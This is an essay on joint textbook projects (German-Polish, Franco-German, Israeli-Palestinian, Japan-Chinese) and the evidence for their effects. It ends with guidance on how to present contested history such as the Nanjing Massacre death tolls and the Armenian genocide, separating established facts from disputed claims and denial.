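Christian Democratic politicians and the League of Expellees, which represented Germans from the lost territories, accused the commission of falsifying history. Opponents published "Alternative Recommendations". *Die deutsch-polnischen Schulbuchempfehlungen sowie die "Alternativ-Empfehlungen" und ihre Aufnahme in Polen* (Kuhn, 1979) discusses these alongside the originals. The critics had a serious point, whatever their motives. If historians leave out a crime so that talks can continue, a government has in effect decided what pupils will learn, and the text looks more trustworthy than a national one because scholars from both countries have signed it. Porta Polonica concludes that politics sometimes forced the historians to set aside historical truth.

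The historians argued in their defence that they could improve schoolbooks only by continuing to meet. Mertineit, the German chair after Eckert, argued that the Polish side had given up old clichés about West Germans wanting revenge. The commission returned to several difficult subjects, as it had promised, but Katyn remained off limits. In May 1985, during a conference on Germany and Poland from 1933 to 1945, Mertineit raised it inside the presidium at the request of the West German foreign ministry. Markiewicz replied that the inscription on Warsaw's Katyn memorial, "To the victims of fascism", might mean that Nazi aggression had created the conditions for the massacre. He added that he understood if this didn't satisfy his colleagues, and the commission said nothing about the matter in public.

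This defence is more convincing for "expulsion" than for the pact. The recommendation on population movements described what had happened to the Germans, though in mild terms, while the recommendations on the war omitted the Soviet invasion of Poland. On the Teutonic Order, the historians had at least told readers that they disagreed. They may not have been able to do even that for the pact, but leaving the gap unacknowledged misled readers more than admitting it would have.

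### A textbook for French and German pupils

Recommendations leave the writing to each country's textbook authors. *Histoire/Geschichte* went further by providing a complete textbook for the upper years of secondary school in France and Germany. In 2003, about 500 pupils at a Franco-German youth parliament in Berlin asked for a history book with the same content in both countries, to counter prejudices that came from ignorance, according to EuroClio's *Histoire/Geschichte*. The German foreign ministry and the French education ministry took up the proposal.

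Five French and five German historians wrote the first volume, which came out in 2006 and covers the period since 1945. They left the years 1815–1945, which include the wars between the two countries, for the second volume.

DW's *Joint German-French History Book a History-Maker Itself* (2006) reports that the two language editions are 80% identical, with differences on the United States, East Germany, French colonial history and the Christian Church. Peter Geiss, one of the editors, said the team had explained its disagreements instead of hiding them. The French traditionally see the United States as something of a rival, he said, while Germans remember American help with rebuilding after 1945. Communism was an important political movement in France in the 1950s and 1960s, but Germans associate it with dictatorship and Soviet expansion.

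These disagreements are about emphasis and judgement, not facts. The authors also had to reconcile two ways of teaching. Geiss said that German teachers like open questions, which his French partners sometimes found hard to accept.

Geiss told DW that pupils would always find at least two views in the book. Körber (2009), in *The Franco-German history textbook from the perspective of specialist didactics*, looked for them in the second volume and found few. He judged the book strong overall, but found that it compared France and Germany more than it showed historians disagreeing. When the perspective changed, the topic usually changed too. Many exercises also led pupils towards an interpretation the authors had already chosen, and the book gave too little space to other nations' views. Körber called the result a "(bi)national autobiography". Two nations can agree on a story that leaves other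 people out, such as those in the colonies.

### A textbook for German and Polish pupils

The German foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, proposed a German-Polish equivalent in 2006, and in 2008 the two countries' foreign ministers gave the job to the textbook commission. According to EuroClio's *Europe. Our History*, the commission appointed a council of historians to provide academic guidance, while a board of government representatives met the project's leaders once a year.

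The series is *Europa. Unsere Geschichte* in German and *Europa. Nasza historia* in Polish. Unlike the French and German authors, its planners started with the distant past. Defrance, Marcowitz and Pfeil (2009) explain in *Introduction* that the planners thought the centuries before modern nationalism would be easier to write about together. They expected the book to take three or four years. The four volumes came out between 2016 and 2020, the last of them twelve years after the project started.

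The Krzyżowa Foundation, a Polish organisation that promotes European understanding, published an account of the work based on an article by a former project secretary. The team first compared the Polish curriculum with those of the sixteen German states. Polish and German authors then repeatedly exchanged passages and comments, with translations into both languages, and the editors sometimes met every few weeks. The team aimed for almost identical content on every page. They disagreed over matters including teaching methods, translation and how each country remembers the past.

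The same text could not meet both the Polish and German curricula. Polish pupils, for example, have to learn in more detail than German pupils how medieval Poland broke up into duchies. The publishers put such material in a Polish supplement to each volume and left the main text unchanged. Readers can therefore see exactly what was added for Poland, which is harder when two editions differ throughout.

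The book's "Points of View" pages set out different opinions on the same question. On one of them, two Polish historians, Andrzej Ajnenkiel and Włodzimierz Borodziej, disagree about what the Battle of Warsaw of 1920 really was. A page with one "Polish view" and one "German view" would have hidden their disagreement.

### What reached the classroom

There is at least one clear example of a schoolbook that improved after historians from another country criticised it. Faure, in *The Impact of Textbook Diplomacy*, compares two editions of a West German textbook from the publisher Klett. The critics were English historians, who reviewed German schoolbooks in a separate commission. This is how the two editions described occupied Poland, in paraphrase:

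| Subject | 1953 edition | 1962 edition |
|---|---|---|
| The annexed land | Germany enlarged its eastern provinces, and West Prussia and Danzig linked East Prussia to the rest of the country again | West Prussia, Danzig, Poznań and Upper Silesia joined Germany again |
| The Poles who lived there | They were resettled further east | They were ruthlessly deported to the east |
| Their property | Germans returning from the Baltic and Bukovina took over land that had become free | Germans from the Baltic and Bukovina received the Poles' land |
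| Central Poland | It became part of Germany's territory as the "General Government" | Hitler made it a subject territory, where Poles were to live as slave labourers without a culture of their own |

The 1953 and 1962 editions describe most of the same events. But the 1953 edition refers to land that had "become free" without explaining how, while the 1962 edition makes clear whose land it was and describes what the occupation meant for the Poles. Both editions still present the annexation as a reunion, and the later one blames Hitler alone, as Faure points out. Neither passage mentions that the occupiers killed anyone.

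The example comes from a short study by Robert Multhoff in the early 1970s, the only one Faure knows of that explicitly traced such changes. Multhoff had a reason to look for success, because the institute behind the talks was under pressure to justify its work. German books might also have improved between 1953 and 1962 without any English criticism. To find out, someone would have to compare the books the commission reviewed with similar ones it did not.

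The evidence for the German-Polish recommendations is similar. Studies from the 1980s found that West German schoolbooks covered more Polish history after 1976. Faure thinks the recommendations helped, partly because the public argument drew attention to the subject and partly because they gave textbook authors something to rely on. Such authors write about many periods they don't know well, and a text by leading historians from both countries makes a difficult chapter safer to write. He contrasts this with Japan, where authors had no comparable commission with China to rely on and became more cautious about Nanjing. He takes this as confirmation that commissions make authors more willing to cover difficult topics, but the comparison rests on only two cases, and West Germany's improving relations with Poland could also explain the extra coverage. Despite that coverage, the Krzyżowa Foundation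 still sees an imbalance in what Polish and German pupils learn from their textbooks about the neighbouring country.

Most of the available figures on the two joint textbooks describe supply. All sixteen German states approved the first volume of *Histoire/Geschichte*, and Defrance and colleagues report that it sold 80,000 copies in about two years. They also warn that German teachers might use the series only for its pictures and documents and keep their usual textbook for the main account. That would defeat much of the purpose, because the joint view of history is mainly in the authors' text.

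Every German state approved the German-Polish series except Bavaria, which reportedly found too little Bavarian history in it. In Poland, the volume on the twentieth century was still under review after the German edition won a prize in 2021. The project held about 100 workshops for teachers. The Krzyżowa Foundation says the project's influence is already visible in schools but gives no measurements.

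None of this shows what pupils learned. Faure doubts that isolated changes of wording affect them much, since it may take an adult to notice the difference. Researchers could test this by giving some classes the 1953 passage and others the 1962 one, then asking all the pupils a week later what happened to the Poles and who was responsible.

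## Textbook projects that kept the national accounts apart

The West German and Polish historians first met after their governments had signed a treaty. Israeli and Palestinian teachers began writing a schoolbook together in March 2002, during the second intifada, the violent Palestinian uprising that followed the failure of peace talks in 2000. They wrote parallel narratives, meaning two or more complete national accounts placed side by side without being merged. The scholars whom the Japanese and Chinese governments chose in 2006 also wrote separate accounts, but for an official report rather than a schoolbook.

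### Why PRIME's founders gave up on a single account

The Israeli psychologist Dan Bar-On and the Palestinian education researcher Sami Adwan founded the Peace Research Institute in the Middle East (PRIME) in 1998. *The PRIME Shared History Project* (Bar-On and Adwan, 2006) describes how the two sides' existing schoolbooks conflicted. Israeli books called the war of 1948 the War of Independence, while Palestinian books called it the Nakba, or Catastrophe. The first Jewish immigrants were "the pioneers" in Israeli books and "gangs" and "terrorists" in Palestinian ones. Israeli books put the number of Palestinian refugees from the war at 600,000 to 700,000, and Palestinian books put it at more than a million. Most maps in both sides' books left out the other side's towns.

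The founders concluded that the two sides were not ready for a joint narrative and perhaps never would be. They thought people would have to mourn their losses first, which they couldn't do while the fighting continued. In the meantime, pupils could at least learn that there was a second account and that the people who believed it had reasons to.

The clash over refugee numbers doesn't by itself require two accounts. The German-Polish commission dealt with a similar clash over Silesia in a single text by giving both dates and explaining who used which. The founders had a better argument for two accounts. When the teachers first read each other's accounts, they rarely attacked them, and the founders thought this was because each side felt safe with its own.

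Parallel narratives also help with omissions, a problem that the founders stressed less. *A Textbook Case of Parasocial Contact* (Harder, 2016) cites a 2013 study of thousands of passages from Israeli and Palestinian schoolbooks. The study found few passages that demonised the other side, but both sides' books selected events to fit their own story and included little about the other's life and culture. A second author can fill such gaps without the first having to revise their account.

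### How the teachers wrote the book

The founders and two history professors, one Israeli and one Palestinian, chose six Palestinian and six Jewish Israeli teachers. According to *The Other Side of the Story* (2009), they picked people they knew or whom colleagues had recommended, and looked for those interested in cooperating with the other side. The team was therefore not a cross-section of either nation.

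Adwan and Bar-On describe five workshops in *Shared history project*. The first four took place at a hotel in the Old City of Jerusalem between March 2002 and January 2003. Often nobody knew until the last minute whether the Palestinian teachers would get permits to enter the city. At the first workshop, the teachers told one another about their lives, including what they had suffered from the other side's violence. They then split into three mixed groups, each of which listed the important events of the conflict and picked one. The groups chose the Balfour Declaration of 1917, in which Britain promised to support a Jewish national home in Palestine; the war of 1948; and the first intifada, which began in 1987.

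The teachers wrote the accounts partly in mixed groups and partly in national ones. Neither side had a veto over the other's text. The workshops were in English, so the teachers couldn't read both accounts in their own language until August 2002. Most of their questions were practical, such as whether the translation was precise, who a person mentioned in 1908 was, and why one event got so little space. They also planned a glossary of terms that the other side's readers might not know. Each page of the trial booklets had three columns, with one account on each side and an empty column in the middle for the pupil's own thoughts.

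The teachers took much longer to accept the other account than to write their own. Harder quotes one who was angry at first and felt that the other side's narrative rested on stories and emotions instead of facts. This teacher later accepted the difference but still considered their own narrative superior, and began to feel empathy only after that. One Palestinian teacher left the project after Israeli soldiers bulldozed a kiosk that belonged to a relative.

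Pupils would get the two finished accounts without the years of conversation behind them. Harder argues that reading can partly replace meeting in person, because research has found that television programmes and novels can reduce prejudice. But none of that research was about textbooks, and much of it concerned characters that audiences came to like, while a column of political history has few such characters.

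### What changed between the editions

PRIME produced its first trial booklet in 2002 and a second in 2004, then the public edition, *Side by Side*, in 2012. Harder compares passages from the first booklet and the 2012 book. In the booklet, the Israeli account of Zionism begins with the spread of Enlightenment ideas among European Jews in the nineteenth century. The 2012 version first explains that the Romans had exiled the Jews, and that only about 24,000 of some 8 million Jews lived in the Land of Israel before the movement began. A Palestinian pupil who has never learned Jewish history would need that background.

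The Palestinian account of the Balfour Declaration was no milder in the later version, which still calls the declaration a crime and adds a reference to an "unholy relationship" between British colonialism and Zionism. It also adds the argument that promising to protect the rights of "existing non-Jewish communities" implied that Arabs were a minority when they were the majority. Readers can check this argument against the declaration and population figures, whereas they can only agree or disagree with the word "crime".

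Although the accounts stayed separate, the Israeli and Palestinian writers influenced each other, and each side also began to include things that mattered to the other. The 2012 Palestinian account calls the persecution of Jews in Europe a serious crime against humanity, while explaining why Palestinians saw no reason they should suffer for it. The Israeli account acknowledges that the Jewish majority distrusted and discriminated against the Arabs who remained after 1948. Harder found no such recognition in the earlier booklets.

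*Side by Side* prints the Israeli account on the left-hand pages and the Palestinian account on the right. The facing pages don't match event for event, so readers have to finish one account of a period and then start the other. They also have to work out for themselves exactly where the two contradict each other.

### What pupils made of two accounts

In the first classroom trials, some Palestinian pupils wanted to meet Israeli pupils and discuss the texts with them. Some Israeli pupils doubted that anyone was really teaching the same texts in Arabic. Other pupils immediately looked for faults in the other side's narrative, and one teacher's pupils decided that anyone who taught such a book must be a leftist.

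In The Forward's *Banned Textbook Offers a Lesson in Mideast Politics*, Shoshana Steinberg, a psychologist on the PRIME team, said that pupils felt the book challenged their own narrative. They became more interested in its details and "even more confident that their narrative was right". She meant this to reassure critics who feared the book would weaken pupils' loyalty, but it is less reassuring for anyone who hopes parallel narratives will make people question their own side.

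PRIME planned a formal evaluation in the project's third year to compare classes that used both narratives with classes that used one. Writing in 2016, Harder found only anecdotal evidence about pupils, most of it from the teachers who had written the book.

Better evidence comes from Goldberg's *Increasing Understanding or Undermining National Heritage*. Goldberg randomly assigned 100 Jewish and 78 Arab high school pupils in Israel to one of three lessons about the 1948 war and the Palestinian refugees. In the first, a teacher presented the account in an authorised Israeli textbook. In the second, pupils practised reading narratives with empathy, then read excerpts from a textbook with an Israeli and a Palestinian narrative, which matches the description of PRIME's. In the third, they learned to evaluate conflicting Jewish and Palestinian sources as a historian would. The texts were equally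 long and contained much the same information.

Goldberg measured the pupils' interest in the other side's perspective before and after the lesson. About two weeks later, 120 of them joined small Jewish-Arab groups to discuss who was responsible for the refugee problem. Some pupils who had taken none of the lessons did the same, as a control.

| Lesson | Arab pupils' interest, before and after | Jewish pupils' interest, before and after | Discussions that ended in agreement |
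|---|---|---|---|
| One authorised account | 3.87, 3.36 | 3.18, 3.15 | 5 of 13 |
| Two narratives | 3.77, 4.21 | 3.42, 3.45 | 8 of 15 |
| Conflicting sources | 4.00, 4.05 | 3.53, 3.58 | 12 of 16 |
| No lesson | – | – | 4 of 17 |

None of the lessons measurably changed how strongly pupils identified with their nation, although a single lesson might be too short for that. Arab pupils became less interested in the other side's perspective after the authorised account and more interested after reading two narratives. Jewish pupils' interest hardly changed. The authorised account was the Israeli one, so only the Arab pupils had a lesson that gave just the other side's story.

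The discussions are weaker evidence for parallel narratives. Groups that had read two narratives agreed 53% of the time, compared with 24% for groups that had no lesson. By the same formula as for Popov, the margin of error on this 30-point difference is about 32 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The lesson on conflicting sources did clearly better than no lesson, but the experiment is too small to show whether it also did better than the two narratives.

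The recorded conversations suggest how the two lessons might differ. After reading two narratives, one pair asked each other what they would have done as a Jewish leader or a Palestinian villager, but paid little attention to evidence. After the lesson on sources, a Jewish girl mentioned the claim that Arab states had persuaded Palestinians to leave, said she didn't know how true it was, and put most of the responsibility on the Israeli army. Her Arab partner then accepted that some people had fled on their own. Goldberg doesn't treat agreement as the aim of teaching history, and pupils can agree on something false.

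*Looking at their side of the conflict* (2014) reports on 176 pupils who had the same three kinds of lesson, and measures how much responsibility they assigned to their own side. The lesson with two narratives made Jewish pupils accept less responsibility, while the one with conflicting sources made them accept more. The effects were reversed for Arab pupils. Steinberg's remark about growing confidence may therefore apply mainly to the Jewish pupils. Perhaps Arab pupils could be more critical of their own side once an Israeli classroom had acknowledged that side's account. Goldberg's pupils had about 25 minutes of instruction before they started on the texts, whereas someone who gets two narratives from a chatbot has had no such preparation.

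### How both ministries came to ban it

PRIME's founders did not seek approval from either education ministry, because they expected that asking for it during the violence would make the book harder to distribute later. By 2010, 15 pupils at one Israeli school, Sha'ar Hanegev, were reading the book in an optional course. After a newspaper wrote about the course, the Israeli ministry ordered the school to stop. According to Right to Education's *Israeli Education Ministry bans textbook that offers Palestinian narrative* (2010), the ministry said it had rejected the book five years earlier. Israel's ambassador to Sweden, however, had written that the project "warmed my heart".

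The Palestinian ministry's position is less clear. In October 2010, JMCC and JTA reported that the ministry had approved the book for two high schools near Jericho. According to Harder, the ministry then denied this and banned the book too. The Forward found almost all of the 2,000 printed copies in a warehouse near Bethlehem.

According to Rom-Rymer's *Textbook Tussle* (2010), the Israeli education minister, Gideon Saar, objected that no other country would treat its own founding as a catastrophe in its official curriculum. That is an argument about patriotism. Harder quotes a better argument from Saar, that schools could teach the other side's perspective but not as though it were fact. The *Jerusalem Post* supported the ban for a similar reason. It accused the book of assuming that there are no objective historical truths, and its example of a falsehood was the Palestinian account's description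 of Zionism as "an imperialist political movement".

Harder replies that factual errors are unlikely because history professors supervised the work. The professors could have caught a wrong date, but PRIME had no procedure for a claim that only one side accepted, because the project was designed so that neither side had to accept the other's account. The layout shows readers which nation's account they are reading, but within each account a disputed judgement can look like an undisputed date. Readers would need to know who accepts a particular claim and what supports it.

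Asking the ministries first would have had a drawback too. Barbara Christophe of the Georg Eckert Institute writes in EuroClio's *Which kinds of educational media triggers conflict* (2019) that textbook projects usually have to choose between two bad options. If they involve officials early, as in Bosnia and Herzegovina, the officials may impose thousands of small compromises. If they leave officials out, the book may never reach a classroom. The German and Polish historians had accepted the risk of compromises, while PRIME accepted the risk that its book would not reach classrooms.

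### Ten historians from each country

The Japan-China Joint History Research Committee grew out of an agreement between President Hu Jintao and Prime Minister Shinzo Abe in October 2006 (China Daily, 2006). Relations had deteriorated under Abe's predecessor, who had repeatedly visited the Yasukuni shrine. Each side had ten scholars. Bu Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led the Chinese side, and Shinichi Kitaoka of the University of Tokyo led the Japanese side. One sub-panel worked on ancient to early modern history and the other on more recent times. Their first meeting lasted two days in Beijing and dealt mainly with the format and dates of future talks, according to History News Network's *China, Japan end first joint study session on bloody history*.

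The scholars wrote separate papers on the same topics. The Japan Times' *Japan, China history report to break new ground* (2010) counts 26 papers, half from each country. In the sections on earlier history, the official report's table of contents lists a Japanese and a Chinese paper under each chapter heading, often with identical titles. In one pair whose titles differ, the Japanese scholar wrote about how "thought and religion" spread and changed, while the Chinese scholar wrote about how "ancient Chinese culture" spread and changed in Japan. Their shared heading gives each country some credit by referring to the spread of Chinese culture and the creative development of Japanese culture.

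The 549-page report came out at the end of January 2010. Both sides agreed that Japan had waged a war of aggression against China from 1937 to 1945, but not on how many people its army killed in Nanjing. AFP's *New study on Nanking fails to bridge Japan, China history divide* reports that the Chinese scholars cited a 1947 war crimes tribunal's finding that more than 300,000 people had died. The Japanese scholars cited estimates including 20,000, 40,000 and up to 200,000. Few people kept careful records in the chaos, so historians may never know the exact number.

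Most readers learned about the report from the news. According to *Report of China-Japan Joint Historical Study* (2016), the full text was available only on the Japanese foreign ministry's website for years, until publishers in both countries released it as a book. Merkel-Hess and Wasserstrom, in *A New Consensus on the Rape of Nanking*, criticise American newspapers and much of the Japanese press for focusing on the death toll. They think the bigger news was that historians appointed by both governments had agreed for the first time about Japan's atrocities and aggression. Chinese papers usually began with this agreement. China Daily's *Japan admits war 'act of agression'* (2010), for example, put it in the headline and mentioned the death toll as a remaining difference.

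The format may have contributed to this. A journalist can see at a glance that 300,000 and 20,000 differ, but has to read two papers to find out what both sides accept. A short joint statement of the history that careful historians on all sides accept would have made the agreement easier to report.

Agreement on aggression also allowed for differences about responsibility. In an interview excerpted by China Digital Times, Kitaoka said that Japan was mostly responsible for what happened in Nanjing, "but not 100 per cent". He blamed the Chinese leader, Chiang Kai-shek, for ordering troops to defend a city that could not be defended and then leaving them there. That is a reasonable criticism of how Chiang conducted the battle, but it doesn't make him responsible for Japanese soldiers killing prisoners and civilians.

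Writing separately did not free the scholars from politics either. They had also studied the years since 1945, but the committee released none of that work. The Japan Times names the 1989 suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests as one of the events on which the two sides' views differed too much. Separate papers should in principle accommodate any disagreement, but both sides still had to be willing to publish them together. Bu nevertheless told China Daily that he hoped later studies would lead to a textbook endorsed by the governments of China, Japan and South Korea.

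### Who has no column

Two national accounts leave out people who belong to neither nation, or who disagree with their own nation's account. One of PRIME's Israeli teachers tried the texts in a class made up mostly of the children of foreign workers, recent immigrants and Arabs. Many had never learned the Israeli narrative, so the teacher had to explain it before introducing the Palestinian one. The pupils accepted both quite easily because, according to Bar-On and Adwan, they identified with neither.

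The founders knew that neither nation has a single view. Adwan had learned in an Israeli prison how much Israelis disagreed among themselves. The Georg Eckert Institute's *PRIME Dual-Narrative History Project* (2009) mentions that the project might later develop several narratives within each community, but *Side by Side* still has one for each. In the Japan-China report, the Japanese scholars' range of estimates showed that historians in Japan disagree about Nanjing, but the single Chinese figure did not show whether historians in China do too.

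Christophe also objects that readers can easily dismiss the other side's account when it is as nationalistic as their own, and that putting several perspectives side by side can seem to invite moral nihilism. She prefers the approach of an exhibition about wartime bombing at the Military History Museum in Dresden, which presents witnesses with opposing views for each bombed city. One is a Jew whom the bombing of Dresden saved from deportation to a death camp. Another is an American journalist ashamed of what his own country had done. A Pole traumatised by the German occupation works for reconciliation, while a Dutchman with similar experiences still hates all Germans. None of them speaks for a whole nation, and their accounts are hard to dismiss as propaganda.

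Witnesses can't replace a historical account, because they don't tell visitors how common each view was or what led to the bombing. Christophe also believes that such contrasts show all claims to historical truth to be illusory. Her example doesn't support that. The witnesses disagree about how to judge the bombing and the people responsible for the war, but those judgements all depend on the bombing and the occupation having happened.

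## Deciding what to state as fact and what to report as disputed

Nations rarely dispute everything about an event. The Japanese and Chinese scholars who differed widely on the Nanjing death toll still agreed that Japan was the aggressor and that its troops committed atrocities. A model would be wrong to call the whole massacre disputed or to give a single death toll as fact. It has to break the event into separate claims and decide whether to state each one as fact or report it as disputed.

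### How to sort the claims

A claim is small enough to sort when it could be true even if the claims around it were false. "The Japanese army killed 300,000 people in Nanjing on orders from Tokyo" contains claims about the killing, the number and the orders, and the evidence for the killing is much stronger than for the other two. Each claim belongs in one of three groups:

- Established: independent evidence supports it, and historians in the nations concerned accept it. The model states it as fact.
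- Disputed among historians: researchers who know the evidence reach different conclusions. The model gives the main positions and explains what they depend on.
- Disputed only by a state or movement, against the evidence: the model states what the evidence shows and, where the question calls for it, adds who denies it.

Four tests help to choose the group. The most important is whether the sources are independent of one another and whether any come from the side that the claim embarrasses. This can be hard to judge. In *The Rape of Nanking*, the journalist Iris Chang cited an intercepted telegram from Japan's foreign ministry as evidence that the Japanese themselves believed as many as 300,000 people might have died. But the ministry was only passing on a British newspaper correspondent's cable, which Japanese censors had blocked.

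Another test is whether historians in all the nations concerned agree. Counting everyone who has written about an event is a bad way to measure this. Askew (2004), in *New Research on the Nanjing Incident*, describes a Japanese magazine's survey of 23 people who had written about Nanjing. He places 15 of them in the "Illusion School", which he defines as people who put the unlawful killings at 10,000 or fewer. But most of that school are not professional historians, and Askew knew of no academic who supported it in English or Chinese.

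Court findings are also evidence, because courts hear witnesses and let the defence challenge them. But judges can decide whether defendants are guilty without establishing an accurate death toll.

It also matters whether the dissent comes from research or from officials and campaigners. Askew distinguishes historians, who change their minds when new sources emerge, from "myth-makers" on both sides, who pick the sources that fit. Kaikosha, an association of former Japanese army officers, also changed its position in response to evidence. In the 1980s it asked its members for testimony to refute the massacre, received much testimony that confirmed it, and expressed regret for the killings.

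If the tests conflict, the sources should count most, since historians and courts depend on them too.

### What is established about Nanjing

The main claims about Nanjing come out like this:

| Claim | Group |
|---|---|
| Japanese troops killed prisoners and civilians on a mass scale and raped thousands of women | Established |
| Japan was waging a war of aggression | Established |
| Officers ordered the killing of prisoners | Established |
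| Leaders in Tokyo ordered the atrocities | Disputed among historians |
| The number of dead | Disputed among historians |
| There was no massacre | A movement's claim, against the evidence |

The evidence for the killing comes from all sides, including the Japanese army. Margolin, in *Japanese Crimes in Nanjing, 1937-38*, quotes an order of 13 December 1937 in which a regiment told a battalion to execute all its prisoners and suggested tying them up in groups and shooting them one by one. American and German residents described what they saw in diaries and letters, and Chinese survivors testified. The Tokyo judges estimated about 20,000 rapes in the first month, while Margolin gives a range of 8,000 to 20,000 from Western witnesses. It is therefore established that soldiers committed rape on a huge scale, but not exactly how many rapes there were.

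Japan's government also accepts that the army killed noncombatants, though it considers the number hard to determine. But its statement, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Issues regarding History*, does not mention rape or the prisoners of war, who made up most of the dead in several historians' estimates. A model that stated only what both governments accept would leave out two of the best-documented facts.

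Fujiwara (2007), in *The Nanking Atrocity*, blames the war mainly on the government and army leadership in Tokyo. Local commanders agreed a truce on 11 July 1937, four days after the first clash near Beijing, but the cabinet resolved the same day to send more troops. Fujiwara was a Japanese historian who had served in China as a junior officer, and he wanted Japan never to fight again, so he had a political purpose. The joint committee's agreement is useful support because its Japanese members did not all share his politics.

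A war of aggression doesn't have to include a planned massacre. Fujiwara found that army leaders in Tokyo had no plan to attack Nanjing when they sent troops to Shanghai in August. They ordered the attack only on 1 December, after the armies in the field had crossed two lines they were not supposed to cross.

A model also has to split responsibility into smaller claims. Margolin concludes that officers organised the killing of prisoners, whereas soldiers attacked civilians on their own initiative and their superiors let them. The Tokyo tribunal convicted the commander, General Matsui, and the foreign minister, Hirota, of failing to stop the atrocities. Historians still can't say how high in the chain of command the orders to kill prisoners originated. At the end of the 1990s, the records of more than 70% of the Japanese units involved were still missing or unpublished.

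### Why the death tolls differ

The judges at the Tokyo trial estimated that over 200,000 civilians and prisoners were murdered in and around Nanjing in the first six weeks of the Japanese occupation, according to the judgment reproduced by WorldCourts. The Chinese tribunal in Nanjing put the number at more than 300,000, and a figure of 430,000 also came up at that trial, according to *A SINO-JAPANESE CONTROVERSY*.

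The Tokyo judges did not get their total by adding up known killings. They listed at least 12,000 people killed at random in the first days, 20,000 men of military age and 30,000 prisoners, which makes 62,000. They also included a "large number" of the 57,000 refugees who were captured, without saying how many. In their verdict on Matsui, they gave a total of only "upwards of 100,000".

To support the figure of 200,000, the judges cited burial societies that had counted more than 155,000 bodies. Most of that count appears to come from one doubtful record. Margolin accepts that the Red Swastika Society buried 42,000 people, but a second society, which had about forty full-time workers, claimed 112,000. It would have had to bury almost 4,400 bodies a day for three weeks in April, and it released its figures only after the war. Even accurate burial records would include soldiers who died in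 battle and miss bodies thrown into the Yangtze.

Historians' estimates also differ because they count different things:

| Estimate by | Number of dead | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokushi Kasahara | Over 100,000, perhaps nearly 200,000 or more | The city and six surrounding counties, from 4 December to March |
| Margolin | 50,000–90,000 | The city and its immediate surroundings, in the first weeks |
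| Ikuhiko Hata | 38,000–42,000 | Leaves out many soldiers killed while surrendering or fleeing |
| Yoshiaki Itakura | 13,000 to about 20,000 | Also leaves out soldiers who had thrown away their uniforms and weapons |

The area counted can be as small as the refugee zone inside the walls, which covered a few square kilometres, or extend to Suzhou, 190 kilometres away. A larger area usually means an earlier start date, since the army was killing people on its way from Shanghai. Fujiwara would in principle count everyone it killed on that march, but he dates the start of the Nanjing atrocity itself to 1 December, when the order to attack came.

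Askew expects that Hata's and Kasahara's estimates would match if they used the same definitions. The difference in area covered can explain only part of the gap. A 1938 survey found about 27,000 civilian deaths in the surrounding countryside. Adding all of them to Hata's 42,000 gives 69,000, short of Kasahara's 100,000. Most of the remaining difference is in captured and fleeing soldiers, of whom Kasahara counts at least 80,000 and Hata about 30,000.

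The case for leaving these soldiers out is a legal one, and it doesn't change how many people died. Most of the less critical writers in the magazine survey regarded soldiers in civilian clothes as illegal combatants whom the army could execute. Hata argues that such executions might have been lawful after a court martial, but the army held none. The army also killed prisoners who had surrendered in uniform. A model should therefore include disarmed soldiers among the victims and mention that they were soldiers.

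Margolin's estimate depends heavily on the size of the garrison. He starts with at most 100,000 Chinese soldiers, then subtracts 25,000 who died in the battle, in the panic or without medical care, as well as 10,000 who escaped and 5,000 who hid. That leaves up to 60,000 whom the Japanese army captured and killed. He adds about 30,000 civilians killed in and near the city, for a maximum of 90,000. But he also cites an estimate of up to 130,000 soldiers just before the final battle, which would raise the maximum to 120,000.

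Whether the figure of 300,000 deaths is plausible depends mainly on how many civilians were in the city when the army arrived. Margolin and the figure's defenders agree that about 250,000 remained afterwards. The defenders assume there had been 500,000 to 600,000. Margolin cites the police chief's figure of 200,000, given two weeks before the city fell, and similar figures in American newspapers. These lower figures make 300,000 deaths within the city very unlikely, although counting a larger area would allow for more deaths.

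A model asked how many people died in the Nanjing Massacre could answer that Japanese troops killed at least tens of thousands of prisoners and civilians, that most historians' estimates run from about 40,000 to 200,000 or more, and that China's official figure is 300,000. It should also explain what the estimates depend on. Not all Chinese historians are committed to the official figure. Sun Zhaiwei, the chief author of a major Chinese study, wrote that historians could discuss raising or lowering it as long as they acknowledged the slaughter.

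The order of the answer matters too. Kasahara quotes a Chinese student who wrote that for Chinese people the massacre is a matter of identity and emotion, not scholarship. If an answer opens with doubts about the death toll, a reader who feels this way could easily take it for denial.

### Rules for numbers and names

These rules for numbers follow from the Nanjing case:

- Give a range, and state the area, the period and the kinds of victim it covers.
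- Name the source of an official figure, and don't put it in the middle of a sentence about historians' estimates.
- Never average. Halfway between 20,000 and 300,000 is 160,000, which is nobody's finding.
- Leave out numbers from writers who deny the event, unless the question is about the denial.

A name can hide a fact or imply a disputed one, even though it can't be true or false in the way a number can. The usual Chinese name is *Nanjing datusha*, "the great Nanjing massacre", and the most common Japanese one is *Nankin jiken*, "the Nanjing incident". Askew prefers "incident" because it sounds more neutral. But a Chinese reader has reason not to find it neutral, because Japan's government also called the whole war in China an "incident", and two defendants in Tokyo said that this was why the government did not apply the rules of war.

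A writer's choice of name for an event doesn't reliably show what the writer believes. Kasahara, who argues for one of the higher death tolls proposed in Japan, called his book *Nankin jiken* ("Nanjing Incident"). In English, "Nanjing Massacre" is a good default because the massacre is established. A model can mention "Nanjing Incident" as a common Japanese name, and should say what happened in the same sentence. Where both names imply something disputed, as with the War of Independence and the Nakba, the model can start with a plain description such as "the 1948 war" and then say who uses which name.

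### The Armenian genocide: facts, label and denial

In the Armenian case, the main argument is about the legal term "genocide". From 1915, the Ottoman government deported Armenians from Anatolia towards the Syrian desert, and massacres, hunger and disease killed a large part of the Armenian population. The deportations and mass deaths are established, but historians still dispute the number of dead, with common estimates running from about 600,000 to 1.5 million.

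Turkey's government accepts that the deportations took place and that many Armenians died. It rejects the word "genocide", describes the deportations as a wartime security measure, and says that people died on both sides. The disagreement is therefore mainly about intent, because the Genocide Convention of 1948 requires an "intent to destroy, in whole or in part" a national, ethnic, racial or religious group.

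Most historians of the period and most genocide scholars conclude that the evidence shows Ottoman leaders intended to destroy the Armenians. They include Turkish scholars such as Taner Akçam, which makes it harder to dismiss their view as that of Turkey's opponents. Ottoman courts-martial after the war also convicted officials of organising massacres. A small minority of academics have argued that the evidence doesn't prove a central plan, so the dissent doesn't come only from the Turkish state. But the state has given the denial far more weight than the research would.

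No international court has ruled on whether the killings of Armenians that began in 1915 were genocide, and nobody has been convicted of genocide for them. Historians have applied the definition and concluded that they were. Many parliaments have also recognised the genocide, but their votes often depend on relations with Turkey and are not evidence of what happened.

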